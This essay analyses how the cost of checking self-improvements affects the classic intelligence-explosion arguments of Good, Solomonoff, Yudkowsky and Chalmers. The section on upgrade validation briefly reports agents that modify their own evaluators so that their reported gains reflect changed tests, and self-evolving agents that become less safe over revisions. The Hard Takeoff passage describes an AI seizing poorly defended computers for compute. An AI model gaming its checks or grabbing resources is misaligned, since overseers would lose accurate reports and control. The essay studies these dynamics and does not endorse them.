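# The cost of checking self-improvements in the classic intelligence explosion arguments

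## What checking an upgrade involves and how its cost can slow growth

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system makes itself more capable or builds a more capable successor, and the improved system then carries out the next round. If the rounds continue until the system is far beyond human ability, the result is an intelligence explosion, a name I. J. Good gave the idea in 1965. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Robin Hanson, David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom later argued over whether it could happen and how fast. Takeoff speed is the usual term for how quickly AI goes from roughly human level to far superhuman.

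Usage varies a little. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) reserve "intelligence explosion" for the case where capabilities go to infinity in finite time. They use "self-sustaining acceleration" for the case where AI speeds up its own progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute.

Each round of self-improvement needs an upgrade, which is a change an AI makes to itself, or a successor it builds, to increase capability. It also needs upgrade validation, or checking for short, which means finding out whether the upgrade really is more capable before anyone relies on it. Checking takes time, computing power and sometimes expert labour, and the conclusion of an argument for explosive growth can depend on where these requirements enter the argument.

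### One upgrade, step by step

Suppose a researcher or an AI agent at an AI company thinks that a different mix of training data would make the next language model better at mathematics.

Having the idea for an upgrade and writing most of its code take only thinking, and AI has already sped up this part a great deal. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, the company's model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the company's newly merged code.

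The team next trains a much smaller model on the new mix as a trial. Setting up the run takes thought, and then the team has to wait for it to finish. AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* said that coding time makes up most of the cost of small experiments, and that teams remove most bugs at small scale before attempting anything larger. But some algorithms work only at large scale, so a good idea can fail the trial.

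The team then compares the trial model with one trained the old way. This is hard because scores are noisy. If two models would each get half of all such questions right, then on a test of 40 questions each will usually score between 34% and 66%, and one can beat the other by ten points through luck alone. Halving the noise takes four times as many questions. Collecting enough answers for a useful comparison is mostly waiting, though interpreting the scores takes thought.

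An improvement that works at small scale may also fail to work at larger scale. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best achievable performance. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using roughly $18,000 of compute, but the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

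If the idea survives, the company trains the full-size model, which takes the longest. Full-scale training is strictly part of building the model, but it is also the first test of the idea at full size. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs took 9.6% of research compute spending at OpenAI in 2024 and, over later twelve-month periods, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, both Chinese companies. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models.

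The last step is to evaluate the finished model. Software can score some tests, but people have to read the output of others. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it.

The cycle time is the calendar time a whole round takes, from design through building to checking. The checking delay is the part of that time spent waiting for test results. A system that thinks a thousand times faster than a person could have the idea in a second and write the code in a minute, but the length of the trial run would still depend on the speed of the chips. Such a system might learn as much from fewer or smaller runs, which would shorten the delay, but that is a separate assumption that needs its own defence.

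### Upgrade validation and the goal check

Everything so far concerns whether the new version is better at the work. The goal check tests whether it still has the goals it was supposed to keep. This is a separate question because an upgrade can double a system's skill at research while making it indifferent to a rule it used to follow, or preserve every goal without improving anything. Testing a system on problems with known answers can largely establish how skilled it is, but provides very little evidence about its goals.

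The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that when agents modify their own evaluators, the gains they report may reflect changed tests rather than better behaviour, which is a failure of upgrade validation. It also cites studies in which self-evolving agents became less safe from one revision to the next, and only a goal check, or something close to it, would catch that. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) raises the more extreme possibility that a single unaligned AI could deliberately corrupt all of its successors.

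Many of the classic texts discuss only the goal check, so a passage about a machine taking great care over its successor can seem to be about the work of validating an upgrade when it is about whether the successor will keep the machine's goals. The incentives for the two checks also differ. A system that aims to become more capable has a reason to validate its upgrades, because skipping validation risks its own progress, but skipping the goal check may not slow it down at all.

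### A share of effort, or a delay in every round

A common growth law in this literature is

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^r$$

where $A$ is the system's capability, $k$ is a constant and $r$ measures how strongly present capability feeds further improvement. With $r = 1$ growth is exponential, and capability doubles in equal periods. With $r > 1$ the doublings come closer and closer together until the curve goes vertical at a finite date. Forethought calls any growth with such a date singular. Hardly anyone expects a real quantity to reach infinity; the claim is that the curve may fit for a long stretch before something stops it.

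The mildest assumption is that checking takes up a fixed share $s$ of all effort. Growth then falls to $(1-s)kA^r$, and every level of capability takes $1/(1-s)$ times as long to reach, which is twice as long if $s = 0.5$ and ten times as long if $s = 0.9$. The curve keeps its shape and still goes vertical at a finite date, because the time until that date is the sum of the times that all the small steps upward take, and multiplying a finite sum by ten leaves it finite.

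By Denain and Wu's spending figures, $s$ would have been about 0.9 of research compute if everything at OpenAI outside the final runs had counted as checking. The true share must be lower, since that spending also covered synthetic data and basic research. Even so, a several-fold slowdown is enough to turn a one-month takeoff into one that lasts half a year.

A delay behaves differently. Let each round take a design time $d$ plus a checking delay $v$, and let each round multiply capability by $1+g$. The growth rate is then

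$$\frac{\ln(1+g)}{d+v}$$

As the system thinks faster, $d$ shrinks towards zero. The growth rate would then rise without limit if there were no delay, but a fixed delay makes it level off at $\ln(1+g)/v$, so growth becomes ordinary exponential growth. The table shows an invented case in which capability doubles every round, the first design takes 180 days, and each later design takes half as long as the one before.

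| Rounds completed | Capability | Days, no checking cost | Days, half of effort on checking | Days, 30-day checking delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 180 | 360 | 210 |
| 5 | 32 | 349 | 698 | 499 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 360 | 719 | 660 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 360 | 720 | 960 |

At first, the 30-day delay looks like a much smaller burden than devoting half of all effort to checking, but by the twentieth round it accounts for nearly all of the cycle time. Infinitely many rounds fit into 360 days without any checking, and into 720 days if half of all effort goes to checking, but they would never finish if each round included a 30-day delay.

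Forethought proves the general version, that when improvement comes in discrete rounds, growth is singular only if capability grows without bound and the round times shrink fast enough that their infinite sum is finite. If rounds have a minimum duration, that sum is infinite, however large the gain per round. Growth is then exponential if each round gives the same proportional gain, and linear if each gives the same additive gain. If the proportional gain increases from round to round, growth can still be faster than any exponential.

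A takeoff can still be fast when each upgrade involves a delay. If capability doubles every round, a 90-day delay allows roughly a sixteenfold gain in a year, while a one-day delay allows 365 doublings. The speed depends on how long the delay $v$ is and whether it stays constant from round to round. A system could also start the next round before the results are in, but it would then be relying on an unchecked upgrade.

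### Wrong verdicts

Checks make mistakes in both directions. Say that a proportion $p$ of proposed upgrades would help, each by an amount $G$, and the rest would do harm, each by an amount $H$. If the check passes a helpful upgrade with probability $q$ and a harmful one with probability $e$, the expected gain per proposal is

$$pqG - (1-p)eH$$

A perfect check would give $pG$. Cheap checks push $q$ down, or $e$ up, or both.

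*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) tested ways of checking edits on small language models whose instructions a second model kept editing. Such systems usually keep an edit if it raises the test score. With 40 test problems and one real improvement hidden among the proposals, 30–42% of the edits that this rule accepted brought no gain on a fresh set of problems, and 10–33% of them did harm. When there was no real improvement to find, the rule still accepted 13 to 21 edits per run, and the most fragile model lost 4.9 points. A stricter statistical test accepted only the real improvement, but when the available gain was smaller, about 18 points, it captured 14 of them while the loose rule captured all 18. These were tiny models with five runs per setting, so the percentages will not carry over to frontier systems, but the trade-off between accepting bad edits and missing real gains should.

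Even careful checking cannot remove every error, at least in theory. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove that no automatic check that always finishes can accept every improvement and reject everything else. Their proof builds a program that runs the check on itself, then performs badly if the verdict was "accept" and well if it was "reject", so either verdict is wrong. The theorem gives no error rate for ordinary upgrades, which are not built to defeat the check. Moser and colleagues also show that limited tests restore the guarantee of a correct verdict, but only about the test score. They construct a chain of upgrades in which the score rises every round while true performance falls.

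In a growth model, mistakes in judging upgrades that cut the expected gain by a constant fraction have much the same effect as spending a share of effort on checking: they slow growth. If the harm from bad upgrades that pass the check outweighs the benefit from good ones, the expected gain is negative and growth stops.

### Checking that gets dearer

The three costs so far stay the same as the system improves. Suppose instead that each unit of improvement costs $a$ to design and $bA^c$ to check, so that the checking bill rises with capability:

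$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \frac{kA^r}{a + bA^c}$$

While $A$ is small, the design cost dominates and growth follows the exponent $r$. Once checking dominates, the exponent is $r - c$. With $r = 1.5$ and $c = 0.5$, the exponent falls to one and runaway growth becomes exponential; with a larger $c$, the exponent falls below one. Cunningham and colleagues express the threshold as an elasticity, the percentage by which the pace of improvement rises when the level of technology rises by 1%. Growth accelerates by itself if the elasticity is above one, is exponential if it is exactly one, and slows over time in percentage terms if it is below one. A checking cost that rises with capability lowers this elasticity, but the drop may come only after early measurements have put it above one.

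A delay that lengthens each round has a similar effect. If capability doubles every round but each cycle takes 10% longer than the last, capability eventually grows as roughly the seventh power of elapsed time, which is slower than any exponential in the long run.

Some evidence suggests that tests are becoming more expensive. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that the skills used in AI research have become harder to measure, even as models gain them quickly. In *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity estimates that having two human experts attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and easily cost a million dollars. New benchmarks also take so long to build that models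 may be able to reach top scores on them before they are finished. AI does not yet help much with this work. METR staff judged none of the evaluations that AI models designed for them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

This evidence is weaker than it looks. Those expert hours are for comparing AI with people, and a developer who only wants to know whether the new version beats the old one doesn't need them. A million dollars is also very little compared with the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. The time it takes to build a test seems to be a more serious constraint than the money.

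METR's study of Anthropic also showed no sign of this slowdown, according to Mowshowitz (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* summarises the study as finding that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns in sight. Outsiders cannot examine most of the basis for that finding, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Cunningham and colleagues suggest why fast progress now need not rule out a later slowdown. They expect AI to help most with improvements that take few resources to verify, such as making a trained model run more efficiently, and less with new architectures, which take many. Growth could then speed up briefly and stall on the improvements that are hard to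 check.

### Three questions for the classic arguments

Does the author identify the cost of finding out whether an upgrade works, separately from the cost of keeping the system's goals intact? Does the model include that cost as a variable or a stated assumption, or does the author mention it only in passing? Would adding it change the conclusion?

How much checking weakens an argument for an intelligence explosion depends on what the argument claims. A delay of a month per round of improvement doesn't affect the claim that machines will eventually far surpass us, but it could defeat the claim that they will do so within days. The claim that growth becomes infinite in a finite time still holds if checking takes up a fixed share of the effort, as long as that share is less than all of it. It fails if checking delays every round by at least some fixed minimum.

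## I. J. Good's argument and the speed explosion, 1959 to 1985

I. J. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), needed two sentences to get from a definition to an intelligence explosion. Good was a British statistician, and his argument has four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine can far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. This is true by definition.
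2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Steps 1 and 2 establish only that the machine would be better than people at designing machines. Step 3 also requires that people designed the first such machine, so that a better designer could improve on their work. Chalmers (2010) adds this premise in *The Singularity*. Step 4 requires that the gains not shrink too quickly. If the first redesign added 50%, the next 25%, and the gains kept halving, the machines would never reach two and a half times their starting level. Chalmers's proportionality thesis, that more intelligence brings at least proportionally more ability to design intelligent systems, is meant to rule out such cases.

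Much depends on what "design" means, and Good did not say. If it means drawing up plans, step 2 is plainly true, but it implies only that the machine could draw up better plans than people can. Any particular plan might still describe a worse machine. If designing also includes building prototypes and finding out which ones work, step 3 follows more easily, but then part of designing is waiting for prototypes to run, which isn't an intellectual activity.

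### The 1959 version

Good referred readers to three of his earlier pieces on the explosion: a book review from 1951, a lecture at IBM in December 1958, and the essay *The social implications of artificial intelligence*, from a 1962 collection he co-edited. The lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), already contains most of the argument. Good expected that once someone had designed a good enough machine, perhaps at a cost of $100 million, people would set it to work designing an even better one. He thought an "explosion" would clearly occur at that point.

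In the lecture, Good also made a claim about takeoff speed that is absent from his two famous sentences of 1965. He thought that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was close to some critical size. There would then be "only a very short transition period" before excellent machines were plentiful. He wanted more work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers because it would lengthen the transition and give people time to adapt. He therefore expected a fast takeoff because of the threshold, and he did not estimate how long one round of redesign would take.

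Good worried about the machines' goals in both texts, which bears on the goal check but not on upgrade validation. In 1959 he said the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. In 1965 he called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people would need to make, provided it was docile enough to explain how to control it.

### The costs that Good counted

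Good paid a lot of attention to cost. The engineer B. V. Bowden had argued on British television that a machine only as intelligent as a person was not worth building, because people can more easily produce human brains by having children. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build it could build an ultraintelligent one at "double the cost". He gave no calculation for the factor of two. He estimated that simulating all the neurons of a whole person would cost about a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars per artificial neuron. He also thought that spending more on components could make up for a less ingenious design, so that a careless design with ten trillion components might do as well as a good one with a billion.

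Good also counted instruction. The machine would learn much as a child does, through positive and negative reinforcement, and a person would do much of the early teaching. Good wanted the machine to be fluent in ordinary language partly so that its instructor could teach it quickly. This teaching is the closest his account comes to a delay in every round of self-improvement. If a new network must be educated before it can do anything clever, nobody can tell how good its design is until that education is well under way. Good did not apply this reasoning to machines designed by other machines.

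The third cost comes up in a discussion of perception. Good wrote that a rational agent should maximise expected utility but must also allow for "the expected cost of information handling including theorizing". This is why a listener does better to remember the word and forget the exact sound. The principle is general enough to cover a machine deciding how thoroughly to test a change to itself, but Good applied it only to decisions in general, so he did not arrive at a checking cost in 1965.

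### Experiments for people, none for the machine

Good describes many experiments when the designers are human. He expected them to settle the machine's parameters, and even the design philosophy, by successive approximation, "using speculation, theory, and experiment". One of his examples closely resembles how AI companies now work. He suspected that the thinness of the human cortex mattered to how it functions, and suggested that if mathematics could not settle the question, someone might build an artificial network measuring 50 by 10,000 by 10,000 neurons. This would contain five billion neurons, about as many as he thought the cortex has. Smaller experiments would "naturally be tried first", and designers would need theory to work out how to scale the brain's parameters down to a model with fewer parts.

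Good warned that without advances in theory, the amount of experimentation "might be prohibitive". He had made the same point in 1959 about the perceptron, Frank Rosenblatt's early neural network. Relying on simulation alone could require a very large number of experiments, he argued, and correct theorems would reduce the work considerably.

Once the machine takes over as designer, the two sentences that lead to the explosion include no experiments. Good's excuse is that he cannot foresee the principles later machines will follow: "Who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" His uncertainty is reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with his claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, because how much testing a redesign needs depends on those principles.

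The omission is odder because Good had already asked how a machine could know that it had improved. In the 1959 lecture he defined learning as using experience to modify a procedure in a way that tends to improve it. He then defined a higher type of learning, which improves the method of modification, "and so on". This is an outline of recursive self-improvement, and it includes experience in the definition. A few lines later he considered a machine that rewards itself whenever it finds a better way of classifying what it senses, which requires some way of detecting the improvement.

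Good thought a formula could measure how well a classification scheme works in simple cases, such as when the things to classify are points that fall into clusters. For more general material he found it "not easy to provide such a criterion". He suggested scoring hypotheses by their simplicity and then updating on evidence, falling back on something like aesthetic pleasure where no explicit measure existed. He describes the explosion seven pages later and does not return to the problem there. If there was no general criterion for a better classification in 1959, there was also none for a better mind, which is surely harder to recognise.

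### Testing as an intellectual activity

A defender of Good could reply that the argument doesn't need a separate premise about checking, because testing is an intellectual activity and an ultraintelligent machine by definition far surpasses people at it.

This is right about a large part of the work. Someone has to decide which experiment would be most informative, notice that a result is an artefact, and stop a hopeless trial early. A machine that did all this much better than people would need fewer trials. Suppose human engineers would run a hundred three-day trials, one after another, and the machine could learn as much from five. The machine would finish in 15 days instead of 300. Better theory would help too, for the reason Good gave.

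But even a machine far better than people at testing must wait for results, and in the example it still waits 15 days, however fast it thinks. Only a theory good enough to predict the result could remove the last test. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to be a huge neural network that learns from experience, and he expected his own theory of the brain to explain its behaviour only partly. It is hard to predict from theory how that kind of machine will behave, though its successors might be different.

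The reply therefore defends Good's 1965 conclusion that machines would leave human intelligence far behind, since that conclusion gives no date. It defends his 1959 claim of a short transition less well. Crossing a critical size could still suddenly turn a useless machine into a useful one, but if the excellent machines come from repeated redesign, the length of the transition depends on how long each redesign takes to test.

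### The halving series

The best-known argument that does put a time on each round is about speed. Chalmers calls it the speed explosion and treats it as logically separate from the intelligence explosion: computers could design ever faster computers without becoming any cleverer in other respects. He quotes a version that Yudkowsky wrote in 1996. Computing speed doubles every two years of work. If AI systems as capable as people take over the work, the first doubling takes two years. The designers now run twice as fast, so they do the next two years of work in one calendar year, and after that in six months, three months and so on. The total is

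$$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \cdots = 4 \text{ years}$$

and infinitely many doublings fit inside it.

Chalmers adds intelligence to the speed explosion argument. He supposes that each machine needs two years of subjective time to produce a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent, and that this can continue indefinitely. Both speed and intelligence then pass every finite level within four years. He grants that this is physically impossible, but thinks the argument still gives some reason to expect both to go far beyond human levels in a relatively short time.

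A hundredfold gain in intelligence takes 49 rounds, since 1.1 to the 49th power is about 107. By then the designers are so fast that the 49th round lasts less than a quarter of a microsecond, in which light travels about 67 metres. In that time the machine has to design and build its successor and establish that the successor is better.

If each round also required a month of testing that faster thinking could not shorten, the design work would still take four years in all, but 49 rounds of testing would add 49 months, so the hundredfold gain would arrive after about 8.1 years. The month is an illustrative figure that neither Chalmers nor Yudkowsky proposed. Any fixed delay per round removes the finite limit on total time. Once design time became negligible, each round would take a month and intelligence would grow by 10% a month, or roughly threefold a year.

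| Fixed testing time per round | Years to a hundredfold gain | Growth in intelligence after that |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | Infinite by the end of year four |
| One day | 4.1 | About 10% a day |
| One week | 4.9 | About 10% a week |
| One month | 8.1 | About 10% a month |
| One year | 53 | About 10% a year |

A day of testing per round is enough to remove the infinity, but it hardly changes when the hundredfold gain arrives.

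The assumption that the delay is fixed is hard to defend in this setting. Each new machine runs twice as fast, so a software test of constant size would take half as long every round, and speed would still become infinite in a finite time. This would be true even if the tests sped up much more slowly. If the first test took a month and each later one took 1/1.1 as long as the one before, all the tests together would take 11 months, and speed would become infinite after four years and 11 months instead of four years. A fixed delay requires a step that doesn't speed up with the processors, such as manufacturing a chip, running it long enough to see whether it fails, or having a person inspect the results. It could also come from tests that grow in proportion to the speed of the machines that run them.

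Readers of the Extropians mailing list, where Yudkowsky posted a short version of the series, doubted from the beginning that computer power would double every two subjective years. Hanson (1996) asked for a more detailed argument. Kitchen (1996) pointed out that engineers already relied on computers to simulate circuits, check design rules and analyse heat. Computers had been speeding up their own development for years, so Kitchen expected AI designers to bring a shorter but still constant doubling time. Sullivan (1998) also mentioned programs that simulate a chip before anyone builds it, and saw no reason why the next step should be explosive rather than exponential.

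Simulators and rule checkers are tools for checking, so this discussion was about validating upgrades, though it didn't use that term. It partly supports both sides. Faster computers can clearly speed up checking, but decades of such help had not produced the shrinking series, either because some other part of the cycle had not sped up or because each generation of chips was harder to design and check than the last.

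Yudkowsky (1998) replied that the series illustrated positive feedback and did not describe a plausible situation. He said that nothing justified continuing the doublings forever, and that the scenario left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and gains in intelligence as opposed to speed. He still defended it as a lower bound, arguing that those omissions made it pessimistic. Hanson (1998) objected that it might be far too optimistic in other respects to serve as one. It would be too optimistic, for example, if each round needed a test that could not be shortened. In his reply, Yudkowsky also guessed that the singularity would come between an hour and a year after the first AI with greater-than-human scientific abilities. A month of testing per round would rule out the one-hour estimate and allow at most twelve rounds in a year.

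### Solomonoff's model

Chalmers credits the speed explosion to Ray Solomonoff, an AI researcher who attended the 1956 Dartmouth meeting that is often treated as the start of the field. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, did derive an infinity, but from a growing population of artificial researchers instead of a series of shrinking rounds. His model has two equations:

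$$\frac{dc}{dt} = Rx, \qquad \frac{d \ln x}{dt} = Ac$$

Here $c$ is the size of the computer science community, counting machines, with the human community set at 1. The amount of computing power that a dollar buys is $x$, and $R$ is the rate of spending on AI researchers. In the first equation, money buys more researchers as computing gets cheaper. In the second, computing gets cheaper at a rate proportional to the number of researchers. Solomonoff chose $A$ so that a community of constant size 1 would double the computing power per dollar every four years, roughly the trend he saw in 1985. Combining the equations gives

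$$\frac{dc}{dt} = \frac{A(c^2 - 1)}{2} + R$$

Because of the squared term, a large community grows at a rate proportional to the square of its size, so it reaches infinity at a finite date for any positive $R$. Solomonoff expected that in about forty years, ten thousand machines, each with the computing power of a human brain, would cost $100 million. If $10 million were spent each year from then on, which makes $R$ equal to 0.1, the community would reach infinity in about 11 years.

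Neither equation has a term for testing. Solomonoff mentions it only in his milestones, where he says a general theory of problem solving would have to cover "devising and testing new concepts". But $A$ does include testing time, because the four-year doubling time came from real engineers, who had to build and test their chips. Solomonoff tacitly assumed that testing gets faster in proportion to the number of researchers. By the time the community is a hundred times its original size, the doubling time has fallen from four years to about two weeks, including the time to design, manufacture and test the new hardware.

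Suppose instead that one month of each four-year doubling is testing that extra researchers cannot shorten, while the other 47 months shrink as before. The infinity disappears, as it does from the halving series. But with $R$ at 0.1, the community still grows hundredfold in a little over 11 years, only about six months later than it would without the testing. Most of those years pass while the community is small and each doubling is slow, so a month of testing matters little until the community has grown about fiftyfold. The hundredfold growth was the forecast Solomonoff wanted. He called infinity "a bit high" and said that infinities in science usually mean the equations have broken down. His own doubt was whether new technologies would keep making computing cheaper.

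Solomonoff's second equation assumes that twice as many researchers would halve the doubling time, a weakness that a month of testing does not capture. In *Singularity*, Hanson (1998) objected to Yudkowsky that hardware doubling times had not changed in proportion to the number of people doing hardware research, though he had no figures and asked whether anyone did. If he was right, the objection applies equally to Solomonoff. Hanson did not say why extra researchers had not made a proportional difference. Waiting for chips to be manufactured and tested could be part of the reason, and so could the growing difficulty of finding the next improvement.

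## Yudkowsky's case for a fast takeoff in the 2008 debate

Robin Hanson, an economist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, spent the last weeks of 2008 arguing about takeoff speed on their shared blog, Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky worked at the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which later collected the posts in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

Yudkowsky claimed that at some point a single AI system would become far more capable than all others, in weeks or hours rather than years or decades. He called this "AI go FOOM". He expected the takeoff to be local, with one system keeping most of the gains, whereas Hanson expected many developers to share them.

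A takeoff lasting only weeks leaves little time for testing. If it took twenty successive doublings of capability, finishing in four weeks would allow an average of about 34 hours per doubling for design, building and checking combined.

### What sets the speed of progress

Yudkowsky used "optimization process" for anything that searches for better solutions, including natural selection, a human engineer and an AI. He broke its speed into three factors. The optimization slope is the number and quality of the improvements within reach of the search. Optimization resources are what the search has to work with, such as computing power, sensory bandwidth and trials. Optimization efficiency is how well the search uses them. For a company trying out new mixes of training data, the slope depends on how many mixes beat the current one, the resources include chips and trial runs, and efficiency depends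 largely on how well the company chooses which mixes to try.

He also sorted the work that goes into a mind and its products into five levels:

1. Metacognitive: whatever builds the mind. For people this is natural selection. For an AI it is the programmers at first, and later perhaps the AI itself.
2. Cognitive: the mind's basic algorithms, which in people are the workings of neural circuits.
3. Metaknowledge: knowledge about how to discover things, such as scientific method.
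4. Knowledge: how gravity works, for example.
5. Object level: a particular problem, such as building a bridge.

Over human history, the lower levels have improved one another while the top level has hardly changed. In Yudkowsky's summary, steady natural selection produced roughly linear or mildly accelerating progress in brains, and roughly constant brains then produced exponential or slightly faster progress in knowledge and technology.

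An AI could connect the bottom level to the top. Suppose someone asks it for a better algorithm than X for storing and retrieving memories. This looks like an ordinary object-level problem, but if the AI's own memory runs on X, it can install the new algorithm in itself. Yudkowsky thought this was very different from inventing farming or science, because neither rewrote the brain.

Yudkowsky says little in this example about how the AI would find out whether its mind works better with the new memory algorithm it has written. Because the algorithm changes how the mind stores everything it knows, its faults might appear only after long use.

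### Folding the curve in on itself

Yudkowsky explained the effect of recursion with a bond. A bond that pays $10 a year, all of which the owner spends, returns $10 after one year, $20 after two and $30 after three. If the owner buys more bonds with each payment, the returns compound. In general, recursion replaces

$$y = f(t) \quad \text{with} \quad \frac{dy}{dt} = f(y)$$

so that progress depends on what has already accumulated instead of on the date. For the bond, $y = mt$ becomes $dy/dt = my$, and a straight line turns into an exponential.

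A process that is already exponential changes more drastically. Yudkowsky let $R(t) = e^t$ be the speed of computer chips after $t$ years of research, then imagined that the researchers were themselves software running on those chips. Their subjective time $y$ would pass at the speed of the chips, which gives

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = R(y) = e^y, \qquad y = -\ln(C - t)$$

and $y$ goes to infinity at the finite time $C$. This is a continuous version of the halving series he had written down in 1996.

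The feedback has to be repeatable. In a second version of the bond story, a friend who earns $100,000 a year buys one $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year, and believes he is taking advantage of recursion. His total earnings over $t$ years only rise from $100,000t$ to $100,500t$. Yudkowsky compared this to an optimizing compiler, a program that translates other programs into fast machine code. If it compiles itself, it might run 50% faster, but it still applies the same optimizations, so a second pass gains nothing.

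Bonds are a convenient example because the buyer knows the interest rate in advance. An AI that invests effort in an upgrade is more like someone who buys shares in start-ups and has to wait to see which ones succeed. The AI can't safely reinvest a gain until it knows the upgrade worked.

Yudkowsky did not offer these equations as a forecast. He wrote, "I do not think you can really solve equations like this" to describe a real self-improving AI, and later added that real life would include "all sorts of discrete jumps, bottlenecks, bonanzas, insights". He expected recursion to amplify even small irregularities, so he made only qualitative predictions. A delay for checking in every round could change the qualitative conclusion he drew from the form of the equations, though it would be unfair to fault the equations themselves for omitting checking when they omit nearly everything else.

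### Trials as a resource

Yudkowsky listed trials among the resources in his scheme, which treats testing as something an AI can have more or less of. An AI that obtains a hundred times as many computers can run a hundred times as many trials at once, but if each trial takes a week, the AI must still wait a week for the results. It is not obvious where that delay fits in a list of resources.

In the chapter "Hard Takeoff", Yudkowsky imagined an AI on a thousand processors that would need fifty years to "engineer/implement/refine" the changes it already has in mind. It then takes over poorly defended computers on the internet, or rents a lot of computing power. He allowed that ten thousand times the computing power might give only a tenfold speed-up. That would still cut the fifty years to five, after which each improvement would make the next one come sooner. If one of the fifty years were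 testing that extra computers could not shorten, the work would take 5.9 years with a tenfold speed-up, and slightly more than one year even with a thousandfold speed-up.

The word "refine" is the closest the chapter comes to mentioning testing or debugging an upgrade. A reader commenting under *Hard Takeoff* complained that Yudkowsky underestimated empirical knowledge, as though the AI could just sit in a cellar and think. The chapter contains part of an answer. Yudkowsky suspected that people make poor use of the experimental data they already have, so a better reasoner could learn a lot before running any new experiment. That would reduce the number of tests needed. It would help an AI less when testing a new design of its own mind, because nobody has yet collected data on how that design behaves.

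"Permitted Possibilities and Locality" mentions checking twice. Yudkowsky described three paths for an AI. On one of them, the programmers understand intelligence well enough to build a mind whose changes to itself are "provably correct or provably noncatastrophic". He accepted that the need for precision would slow this AI down, and that it would sometimes have to hold back because its goal system was not yet "verified enough". This checking mainly concerns the AI's goals, although a proof that a change is correct might also cover whether it works. He mentioned no such slowdown for the AI he feared most, which careless programmers build by trial and error and which then improves itself without proofs, even though that AI would have the most need to test its upgrades in order to keep getting better.

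The other mention concerns human workers. Yudkowsky listed the effort of checking people's results among the reasons fast AIs would not bother to employ them, and asked who would trust "a giant messy undocumented neural network", meaning the human brain. Today's leading AI systems are also neural networks that their makers only partly understand. If messy networks are hard to check, such an AI would have the same difficulty checking its own successor.

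Yudkowsky came closest to including a delay for checking in "Sustained Strong Recursion", where the researchers run on their own chips. He counted their research time as time spent "thinking and experimenting and building", and assumed that robotics would give them faster hands and senses as the chips improved. He said that if hands and senses were the main limit, the same equation should use the rate at which those improved instead of the rate at which the chips did. In this scenario, experiments therefore speed up along with thought, or at least as robotics improves.

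Yudkowsky even included a bottleneck in his scenario. He supposed that chip progress would stall from 2020 to 2030 with ordinary human researchers. For researchers running on chips, the stall would last ten years of their own time. If they had started at human speed in 2008 and doubled their speed after every 18 months of their own time, they would be 256 times faster when the stall began, and it would last about two weeks of calendar time. But if one of those ten years were spent waiting for a chemical process or a reliability test that faster researchers couldn't speed up, the stall would last more than a calendar year.

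Yudkowsky did reject testing in two other places, but as a way to check an AI's goals. He told Hanson that testing could not show that an AI's values were right, because the AI would later face conditions unlike those of the test. He also said that a trustworthy AI would have to make "a billion sequential self-modifications" without altering its goals. Testing each modification for one second would take almost 32 years in total. Proofs or tests of large batches could shorten this, and he did not say that all billion modifications would happen during the takeoff. If they did, a takeoff lasting weeks would leave only a few milliseconds for each one.

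### Flatline or FOOM

Yudkowsky's qualitative conclusion was that a self-improving AI "should either flatline or blow up". The process dies out, as it does with the compiler, if each improvement produces too little further improvement, and explodes if each produces more than enough. A smooth rise at a pace people could follow would need exactly the right law of diminishing returns, which he called "the extremely narrow soft-takeoff keyhole".

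Yudkowsky supported this with evidence from evolution. Natural selection searched blindly and at a roughly constant rate, yet it did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*. Human brains are only about three times the size expected for a primate of our size. He concluded that returns had not diminished sharply on the way to human intelligence, and he saw no reason why they should start to for a designer with insight. He dismissed the suggestion that a mind's growing complexity would make it too hard for its designer to improve, in just the way needed for a gentle takeoff, as a fairy tale.

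This is decent evidence that better minds are not prohibitively hard to find, but weaker evidence about the cost of checking them. Natural selection tests each design by letting it live and reproduce, so every round includes a test that lasts a generation, and this never became much faster. Yudkowsky himself described the resulting progress as linear or mildly accelerating.

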